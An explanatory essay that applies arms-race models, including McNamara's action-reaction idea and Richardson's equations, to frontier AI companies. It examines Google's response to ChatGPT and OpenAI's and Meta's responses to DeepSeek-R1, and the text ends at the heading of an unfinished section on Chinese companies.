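# How Frontier AI Companies React to One Another: Releases, Spending and the Race Between Firms

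## What action and reaction mean, for states and for companies

Frontier AI companies train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China are among the best known. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, these companies have brought out new models in quick succession and spent fast-growing sums on chips, data centres and research staff. People inside and outside the industry commonly call this a race, which implies that each company goes as fast as it does because the others do. If companies hurry only because of one another, they could all gain from an agreement to slow down, but companies with strong reasons of their own to hurry would have to give something up.

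A model reaches the public in stages. In the main training run, which can take months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. The company then tests the model for abilities and dangers and releases it, either as a service on its own machines or as an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats computing power as a stock that developers split between training new models and running finished ones. A company that wants to train faster must therefore buy more chips or divert some from serving users. Rivals also see each other's work late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper on AI firms, assumes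 a "deployment lag" before a company's internal capabilities become visible and begin to earn money.

### McNamara's speech

The idea that rivals drive a race by responding to each other comes from the study of weapons. In a speech to news editors and publishers in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued that a nuclear build-up by the United States or the Soviet Union, or even the realistic prospect of one, set off a response by the other, whatever either side intended. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes him as saying, "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race." McNamara's example was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming warheads. If the United States built a heavy one, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to overwhelm it, the United States would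 respond in turn, and after all the spending the two would be roughly where they had started.

Two states can drive each other to arm even if neither is an aggressor. In the abridged text of his speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" about the other side. Two cautious planners who both follow that rule will each arm against a larger force than the other has. McNamara had gone further in private in December 1962, when, according to the transcript that Krepon reproduces, he advised President Kennedy to buy twice the estimated requirement for strategic forces.

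Yet the same speech, the best-known statement of the action-reaction idea, announced that the United States would build a light ABM system against China. Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of a book on bureaucratic politics, shows that the official reasons conflicted. McNamara described the system as a defence against China, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators described it as the start of a large system against the Soviet Union. The first construction work matched their description. The action-reaction idea does not explain the decision on its own, and the chapter looks for an explanation in the differing interests of departments, Congress and the president.

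### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, had begun to put the causes of war into equations decades earlier. For two countries with levels of arms x and y, Richardson wrote:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The terms ky and lx are the reaction, with each side adding arms faster the more the other has. The terms ax and by, which Richardson called fatigue and expense, slow each side more as its own arsenal grows. The constants g and h stand for grievance, which pushes a side to arm even if the other has nothing. Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that ax and by could equally well represent bureaucratic inertia without changing the equations. Richardson regarded the equations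 as a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", not as a theory of good strategy.

Both levels stop changing when the right-hand sides equal zero. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives the solution:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl), y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The resting point is stable if ab > kl, that is, if the product of the two brakes exceeds the product of the two reactions. If ab < kl, each side's additions provoke more additions from the other than the brakes can offset, so a race that has started does not stop.

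If two identical sides have a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10, the condition holds, since 1 is greater than 0.25, and each side settles at 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. With k = 0, neither side reacts to the other and each settles at 10, so half of the level of 20 is due to reaction. Each side would hold 10 for its own reasons, the other side's 10 adds 5, that extra 5 adds 2.5, and the total approaches 20. For identical sides, the share due to reaction is k/a. At k = 0.9, that share is nine-tenths and each side settles at 100. At k = 1.1, both levels rise without limit.

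With the same numbers, restraint by one country also reduces the other's arms. If one loses its grievance (g = 0) and the other keeps it, the first settles at about 6.7 instead of disarming completely, because it still reacts to the other's weapons. The other comes down from 20 to about 13.3.

Whether a race escalates depends partly on what each side reacts to. Richardson also tried a version in which a country responds to the gap between the two arsenals, K(y − x), instead of to the rival's whole arsenal. He called this rivalry, as opposed to fear. The Florida notes show that arsenals never grow without limit in this version, which Richardson thought inadequate because arms races do occur. In the worked example, it would leave both sides at 10 because their arsenals are equal and there is no gap to respond to.

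Stability also depends on the number of participants. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. If a third identical side joins the example and each side reacts to the sum of the other two, the reaction exactly cancels the brake, and all three grow by 10 per unit of time forever. If each reacted only to its strongest rival, they would still settle at 20.

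### Causes inside each side

The rival explanation is that armament grows from causes within each country. Armed services press for new weapons, manufacturers press for contracts, and a programme with enough support goes ahead whatever the enemy does. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and saw armament as the product of each nation's self-centred policy. Nils Petter Gleditsch, another peace researcher, listed many possible causes, including interest groups, authoritarian rule, a country's position as leader of an alliance, and the pull of technology itself. McNamara also gave a version of this view in his speech, describing a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry. Once a weapon works, he said, pressure comes from many directions to buy far more of it than prudence requires.

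Other critics accept that states watch each other but deny that the response is automatic. Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, wrote that the supposed iron law of reaction was "made in fact of plastic", and pointed out that McNamara had cited the growth of Soviet offensive forces as the reason for not building a thick missile defence. A rival's build-up can thus lead to restraint if a response looks too expensive or useless. Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense ten years after the speech, complained that the Soviets built up whether the Americans did or not. In Richardson's terms, that is a small l and a large h. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, makes the same case for the whole period since the late 1960s, arguing that other states did not match American restraint. Krepon replies that the two powers always competed, though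 not always in step, and that the reaction was especially strong when multiple-warhead missiles and missile defences were maturing. On that reading, k is positive but changes from decade to decade.

Military budgets have not settled the dispute, and the reason applies equally to companies. Richardson tested the equations on France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, and the yearly increases, plotted against the total, lay almost exactly on a straight line with a slope of about 0.73. Richardson had assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients. Adding the two equations then gives

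d(x + y)/dt = (k − a)(x + y) + g + h

so the slope is k − a, and a positive slope seems to mean that reaction outweighed the brake. But if each alliance had simply grown in proportion to its own size and ignored the other, the total would have followed the same kind of line. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975) found just this: the figures agree with Richardson's model, and a simpler model of "self-stimulation" could explain them too.

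The gap between the alliances' spending is more useful than their total for distinguishing reaction from self-stimulation. Under reaction, the gap should approach a fixed size, while under self-stimulation an established lead should keep growing. In Richardson's figures, the gap widened from £31.4 million in 1909 to £51.3 million in 1912, then narrowed to £44.4 million, mainly because German spending jumped. This somewhat favours reaction, but five annual figures are weak evidence.

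Later work with longer data series has mostly failed to support Richardson's equations. *Arms Race Modeling*, a statistical study of twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races, found that the two sides' spending was independent in a majority of them. Smith sees limited evidence in the literature for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan looked like the best case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship between their spending seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Smith also cautions that the results depend on the choice of spending measure and statistical form, so a test may fail because of the measurements rather than the idea, and a patient researcher can often find a form that confirms what he or she already believed.

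### From states to companies

For a frontier AI company, x becomes its training effort or its spending, and k the strength of its response to rivals. The brake a becomes the drag of cost. In place of grievance, g becomes self-driven growth: the effort the company would make whatever its rivals did, because of its own customers, investors, research plans or beliefs. (Economists have their own models of innovation races, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces back to work on patents in 1979.)

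The comparison with states is loose in places. A better model brings in sales, whereas an arsenal earns nothing, so part of a company's spending pays for itself and expense is probably a weaker brake on companies than on states. Customers can switch to a rival within days, which gives a company a reason to react that no defence ministry has. Investors can leave too, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that public companies' need to show progress every quarter leaves little room for slow safety work. Since investors compare companies, a rival's success may lead them to demand more of a company even when nobody there mentions the rival. Staff can change employers and take what they know with them. Firms can also merge or fail, so the number of participants can change during the race.

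For the same reason as in 1913, two rising curves of company spending do not prove reaction. A common shock, such as a technical discovery or a jump in demand, can move several companies at once. Several of them buy chips from the same supplier, Nvidia, and a new generation of chips lets all its buyers train larger models in the same year. Their researchers also read the same papers and often reach the same plan independently. Separating these causes takes information from inside the firms. When Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest*, set out to study racing in drug research, they used internal records from ten large pharmaceutical firms, at the level of the single research programme, because a lack of detailed data had left the theory relatively untested. Outsiders have nothing comparable for AI companies. What they have is a set of episodes, and four questions to put to each:

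- Did the response follow the rival's move? A training run takes months, so a model that appears a week after a rival's cannot have begun as an answer to it. At most the company changed the date.
- Does a document or a participant give the rival as the reason? A memo from the time counts for more than a later interview, and an account that embarrasses the speaker for more than one that flatters.
- Did an existing plan change? If the company had already scheduled the launch or ordered the chips, the rival explains little.
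- Did the change cost something, such as money, a delayed product or a shortened safety test? A company can claim to be responding at no expense.

The U.S. decision to deploy missile defences in 1967 followed a rival's move, but the participants disagreed in public about which rival they were answering. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records McNamara's statement that the Soviet Union was already deploying a system. The decision also changed U.S. plans, at a cost in money, because President Johnson had put off construction in January in the hope of arms talks.

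A slow response is still a response. Chen (2005), in *Competitive Dynamics*, a business-school teaching note, predicts responses from a firm's awareness of the rival's move, its motivation to answer and its capability. Any of the three can cause delay. *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses*, a study of moves and countermoves among US airlines, found that actions that took substantial effort drew fewer and later responses. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, competitors with a high stake in the market under attack also reacted slowly. Airlines are very different from AI laboratories, but if the pattern carries over, rivals should respond quickly to a price cut, and late or not at all to a new data centre.

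A response can also be an acceleration, a redirection or an announcement. Acceleration means doing more or doing it sooner, for example by planning a larger training run, starting it earlier or adding chips. Redirection moves existing effort to another task, so total effort stays the same and other work is delayed. Announcement changes only what a company says or when it says it. Only acceleration directly raises x in Richardson's equation, so it matters most to any claim that a race feeds itself.

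Announcements take the least effort of the three and are therefore the weakest evidence. Gao, in a dissertation on consumer electronics makers, argues that firms answer an attack with words because words are quick, need few resources and can be taken back, yet still carry some commitment. Announcements can still affect rivals. McNamara thought that even a potential build-up would provoke the other side, and a company that believes a rival's announcement may respond by actually speeding up.

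A single episode can involve all three. In December 2022, Google declared a "code red", an internal order to put lower-priority work aside and concentrate on the threat from ChatGPT. That was redirection by definition, but we would need separate evidence to tell whether it also made Google train more, or sooner.

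## Google's response to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

Google had its own chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Whether Google responded to ChatGPT with new research or by releasing existing work sooner depends largely on how developed that chatbot was and why Google had kept it from the public.

### The chatbots Google held back

Google researchers published the Transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors, in 2017, and the company used it to improve search results. Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying Meena did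 not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, joined the project, and the team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Executives allowed experiments with LaMDA inside Google Assistant but no public demonstration. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found a chatbot company.

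Google came closer to a release in 2022. It considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference that May, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom the company later fired. Lemoine said that Google dropped the idea after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google instead gave the public AI Test Kitchen, an experimental app with a tightly constrained version of LaMDA. Elizabeth Reid, then a vice president for search, told the Journal that Google had also been demonstrating search with AI-written answers internally since early 2022.

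People at Google gave safety and quality as their reasons for holding back. Four weeks before ChatGPT's release, Google's Zoubin Ghahramani told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to lead the way in letting people mass-produce AI text without controls (Fortune, 2023). In April 2026, Pichai said on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that the version of LaMDA he saw was too toxic to release. It had not been fully trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to teach the model to give better ones.

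Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Grant and Metz noted in The New York Times that advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue. A user who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertisement. Until November 2022, caution and profit both favoured waiting, so we cannot tell from Google's restraint in those years which mattered more.

### The code red

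ChatGPT passed a million users within a week. At a Google staff meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA "for a while". Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose from a wrong answer, according to Newsio (2022). Entrepreneur reported that Dean also said the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". On 5 December, Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution*, judged that Alphabet had little to gain from rushing out projects that earned no money and might damage trust in it.

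Google's managers changed course within weeks. Later in December, Grant and Metz reported the code red, drawing on an internal memo and audio recording. Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to help develop and release AI products until the annual conference in May. The memo and recording, both made in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, are strong evidence that Google changed course because of it.

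Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, met with executives several times that month, according to a Times account carried by Deccan Herald in January 2023. They reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans and pitched ideas for adding more chatbot features to search. A slide presentation laid out Google's plan to introduce more than 20 new products and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features in 2023.

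Google had started work on many of those products before ChatGPT's debut. Less than two weeks after the debut, its Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to go through products that Google expected to launch in May, including an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen. That was too little time to conceive and schedule such products. Li pointed out in December, in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, that Google had already shown some of its image generators and planned to offer them through the second version of AI Test Kitchen. The code red put more people on these projects and gave them a deadline.

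Google's total effort may not have grown much at first. On 20 January 2023, Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, which Pichai said would align its staff with its highest priorities. That looks more like redirecting effort than increasing it, although headcount doesn't show how many chips Google was using to train models.

Pichai disputes part of this story. "I did not issue a code red," he said, laughing, in an interview published on 31 March, Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). He said other people had probably sent emails using the phrase, and he confirmed that he was asking teams to move with urgency and had called Page and Brin himself. His denial is therefore about the label and who first used it. Former and current employees later told Wired that Google had given a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz. OpenAI's chief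 executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" in 2025, when Google's models were gaining on OpenAI's (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025).

### Bard and the new Bing

Pichai (2023) announced Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, in *An important next step on our AI journey* on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. Bard was an experimental service running on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, and only selected testers could use it at first. Google had unveiled LaMDA in 2021, so Bard was existing research turned into a product, and the new work was engineering and testing.

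The next day, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Peers, in *What Google's AI Catch-Up Reveals*, thought the timing was no coincidence. Google may well have picked the day with Microsoft in mind, but Pichai had promised investors a release "very soon" the week before, as Bove (2023) noted in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*. Microsoft's event can therefore have moved the announcement by days or weeks at most. ChatGPT had the larger effect. Google told the Journal that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology, though it had refused to do that with Meena and LaMDA.

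In a promotional clip, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, shortly before Google held an event in Paris that gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day and the company lost $100 billion in market value, while Microsoft's shares rose by about 3%, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

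Headlines attributed the fall in Alphabet's shares to Bard's error about the telescope, but Coulter and Bensinger also blamed Google's disappointing event, and the two came too close together to separate their effects. The shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, so even at the day's low they were still up about 5%. Still, investors were visibly judging Google against Microsoft, and losing $100 billion in market value in a day would have given executives reason to hurry, whatever they thought of OpenAI's research.

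Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would respond, adding, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, puts Google's share of searches at about 93% and Bing's at slightly over 3%. Microsoft had little to lose by offering its users a chatbot, while Google would risk its main source of income by doing the same. When Hard Fork's hosts asked Pichai whether he was dancing, he replied that Nadella had probably phrased it that way to get them to ask.

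Microsoft's $13 billion partnership with OpenAI had produced very little gain in search market share by October 2023, when Nadella testified in the antitrust case against Google (Fortune, 2023). He came to describe his February challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

### Changes to safety review

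The clearest harm from Google's response was to its internal reviews. The best account is Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Google scores products in several categories before release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that compromises might be necessary to speed up launches. Child safety would still have to score 100%. On fairness, the company's term for reducing bias, she said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", and that this could be enough for a launch.

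Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. In February an employee wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note. In March members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

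In the slide presentation that the Times reviewed, Google put accuracy and safety first for the chatbot version of search. For other products it set a lower standard and would try to "curb" hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Pichai told Hard Fork that the green lane was meant to remove the bottlenecks of a large company and that the commitment to safety was unwavering. The Inquirer story described similar pressure to move faster at Meta, where employees were circulating memos that urged faster approval of AI products.

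A faster review could fit both descriptions, but a lower fairness score could not. Gennai's remark is hard to dismiss because it came from inside the company, reflected poorly on it and gave the pace of releases as the reason. Google's reviews also had problems that ChatGPT does not explain. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, and many traced the ethics staff's loss of influence to the departure of the team's two leaders, Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in 2021. Others at Google thought the checks on Bard were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

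### Google DeepMind and the first Gemini model

Bard used one of Google's smaller models. Pichai compared it to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, and said he had held back more capable models until Google could handle them well. Up to that point, Google had responded to ChatGPT by releasing existing work sooner, and there was no clear sign that it was training more.

On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. Google Brain had been part of Google's research division, and DeepMind, where Hassabis was chief executive, was a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Pichai told employees that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", in a message published in *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis). Hassabis wrote of a need for "greater speed" and simpler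 decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). Neither named a competitor. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger the company's latest move to keep from falling behind, but that is the reporters' reading, and the evidence of motive is weaker than for the code red.

Dean, now chief scientist, was to lead the most important joint projects. The first, a series of multimodal models that handle images and sound as well as text, became Gemini. Google released the first version on 6 December 2023, a year and six days after ChatGPT. Gemini is the best candidate in this episode for acceleration in the full sense, because it was a new model that the merged laboratory trained after ChatGPT's release. Even so, Google would have trained some successor to its existing models. It already had PaLM, a more capable model than the one in Bard,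 and in February 2023 Pichai wrote that the largest AI computations were doubling in scale every six months. ChatGPT probably helped to bring the two laboratories together on one model, but there is no record of whether it made that model larger or earlier than it would otherwise have been.

Pichai's later remarks allow a rough estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up the release of Google's chatbot, though not of Gemini. On Cheeky Pint he said that Google had conceived the same product as ChatGPT, in the form of LaMDA, and that in another version of history Google "probably shipped that nine months later or something like that". If he meant nine months after ChatGPT, Google would have released a chatbot around the end of August 2023. It opened Bard to the public in March, which by that estimate was about five months earlier because of ChatGPT. This is an offhand guess, made more than three years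 later by someone with an interest in showing that Google had not missed the idea. The Journal's account of executives turning down repeated requests for release suggests that the wait could have been longer. Pichai also conceded that Google had been "behind in terms of frontier LLM models" (LLM stands for large language model).

### Search revenue or a race for capability

Google may have been protecting its search business, which brought in $149 billion a year, rather than racing to build the most capable AI. Its early moves support this interpretation. Page and Brin discussed chatbot features for search, and when Google released Bard, it took care to say that the chatbot did not replace search and put a "Google It" button beneath the text box.

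Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had followed OpenAI's earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and knew its team was strong, but that users' response to ChatGPT surprised him. Google had held back LaMDA through years of visible progress at OpenAI, then decided to release it, prompted by a few weeks of public enthusiasm for ChatGPT. In terms of Richardson's equations, Google was reacting more to OpenAI's customers than to the power of its models.

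Google's decision to release a chatbot was a reaction to OpenAI. While no other company offered a good chatbot, Google's advertising business was a reason to keep LaMDA in the laboratory. Once OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same business became a reason to release a chatbot, because users who wanted one could now leave. Google had revenue to protect both before and after ChatGPT, so revenue alone cannot explain why the company changed its mind that December.

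ChatGPT also showed companies that there was demand for chatbots. Dean told staff in December that it "really strikes a need that people seem to have", and Google might have acted on that evidence even if a university with nothing to sell had released ChatGPT. In that respect ChatGPT was a common shock to AI companies, which would also account for the memos at Meta. But evidence of demand would not by itself justify a 100-day deadline or a lower fairness threshold, which make sense only if another company might get the users first.

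The search explanation fits less well later in 2023. By October, Bing had taken almost none of Google's share of searches, so a company concerned only with that share had less reason to hurry. Google still released Gemini in December. This does not refute the explanation, because ChatGPT itself was still a threat to search.

Pichai's reply to a proposal to pause training supports the same conclusion. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest. One of Hard Fork's hosts suggested that Pichai could email his engineers and tell them to take a six-month break. Pichai asked what that would mean "if others aren't doing that," and said he saw no effective way to pause without governments. The answer was easy to give and suited a company that had no wish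 to stop, but it concerned training models, not defending search, and the competitors that had set off Google's code red, OpenAI and Microsoft, were both American.

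## How companies responded to DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best widely available one at a small fraction of the price. This put OpenAI in much the same position as Google two years earlier. DeepSeek had begun in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions. Liang had been collecting Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a Stanford University analysis.

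### What DeepSeek released

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model to the public in 2024 with o1, but kept o1's parameters secret and hid its reasoning from users. DeepSeek (2025) published R1's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model, along with six smaller models and a technical paper.

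The paper explained how to build a reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3, a general model that the company had released in December 2024, and trained it by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. Each answer then received a score relative to its group:

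A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four answers are right and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. Because the method scores each answer against its group, DeepSeek did not need the second large model that an older method uses to estimate how well the first is doing. During this training, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

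The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 11 tests with scores for both models and found o1 ahead on six. Its analyst estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories.

The difference in price was much larger. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged developers $60 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that o1 produced, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. Epoch AI's analyst thought most of the difference came from OpenAI's large profit margin, since DeepSeek was selling close to cost. DeepSeek also let people use R1 free in its chatbot.

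### The training cost

The best-known figure from the episode, a training cost of less than $6 million, was for DeepSeek-V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek explicitly excluded earlier research and trial runs, and the calculation does not include salaries or the purchase of chips.

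Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, according to Guo and colleagues. Before DeepSeek published that figure, Epoch AI's analyst had estimated the cost at about $1 million. DeepSeek's figure brings the total cost of the final training of both models to about $5.9 million.

Epoch AI's calculation suggests that DeepSeek's stated cost was plausible, although some people suspected it was too low. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do that in 55 days while running at only 23% of their theoretical speed. Many people wrongly compared the stated cost with the amounts American companies were planning to spend on whole data centres, which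 train many models and also serve users. Mok calls this comparison unfair and notes that DeepSeek's 10,000 older Nvidia chips alone would have cost close to $80 million.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on Monday 27 January. According to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*, the company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street and more than double the record it had set the previous September. Some accounts put the loss at $589 billion. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data-centre businesses rely on Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported. Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day but remained roughly a tenth below their price before the fall.

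Most of the technical news was already public by then. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November and promised to release the model openly, as the newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* described at the time. It had published V3's training cost in December. Then, over the last weekend of January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Investors, like Google's managers in December 2022, took a rival's technology more seriously once the public was using it.

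### Meta's war rooms

Meta had reacted before the shares fell. On 26 January The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers. According to *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), two groups were to work out how High-Flyer had made DeepSeek's models cheaper to train and run, so that Meta could do the same with Llama, its family of open-weight models. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth was to consider how Meta could restructure Llama to be more like DeepSeek's models.

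Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next version of Llama. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill replied that the company regularly evaluated all competing models. That may be true, but it does not explain the four separate groups or Oldham's warning. A Meta employee had also posted about panic in the AI department on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman, Nvidia and Trump weigh in on Deepseek's market impact* (2025). This evidence comes from unnamed employees, so it is weaker than the memo and recording behind Google's code red, but it was unflattering to Meta and came out within a week of R1's release.

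Meta redirected engineers to war rooms to study DeepSeek's methods. Accounts of the war rooms describe what the engineers were to study but not what Meta changed as a result, so it is unclear whether their work affected Llama 4, which Meta released in April. Meta also kept its plans for heavy spending on data centres.

### What OpenAI brought forward

Late on 27 January, Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He said OpenAI would bring some releases forward ("we will pull up some releases"), according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. But he also wrote that OpenAI was mostly excited to keep carrying out its research plan, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*.

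He did not name the releases. The obvious candidate is o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released four days later, but OpenAI had announced it well before R1:

- In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 and o3-mini, and Altman said that o3-mini would arrive "around the end of January".
- On 17 January, Altman said that OpenAI planned to release it in "a couple of weeks".
- On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1.
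- On 23 January, Altman announced that free users of ChatGPT would get o3-mini.
- On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell and Altman promised earlier releases.
- On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, including to free users.

The two statements about the schedule come from Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. Two weeks from 17 January is 31 January, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1. If so, the date could have moved by only a few days, given Altman's earlier statements. OpenAI had shown o3-mini in public a month before R1, so DeepSeek cannot have caused OpenAI to develop it.

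Altman may have meant other products. According to the newsletter article *Reasoning in High Gear*, within days of o3-mini OpenAI released deep research, an agent based on the larger o3 model that searches the web and writes reports. Deep research fits the promise better than o3-mini because OpenAI had not publicly given a date for it, but without a date we cannot tell whether it came early.

DeepSeek may have had more influence on who could use o3-mini. OpenAI had previously limited its reasoning models to paying customers, while DeepSeek offered R1 for free. Three days after R1's release, Altman promised o3-mini to free users, calling the decision "big news" in a post quoted by Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users*. The post came four days before the market fell, so the fall did not cause it. However, Altman did not mention DeepSeek, and OpenAI may have made the decision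 before R1 came out on 20 January.

OpenAI also charged developers 93% less per token for o3-mini than for o1, according to McKay's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini*. That is about $4.20 per million output tokens, still nearly twice R1's price. Again, the trend began before DeepSeek's challenge. OpenAI said it had cut its price per token by 95% since launching GPT-4. It responded on price with a new, smaller model, a pattern that also appears in wider data on releases.

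### Chinese companies

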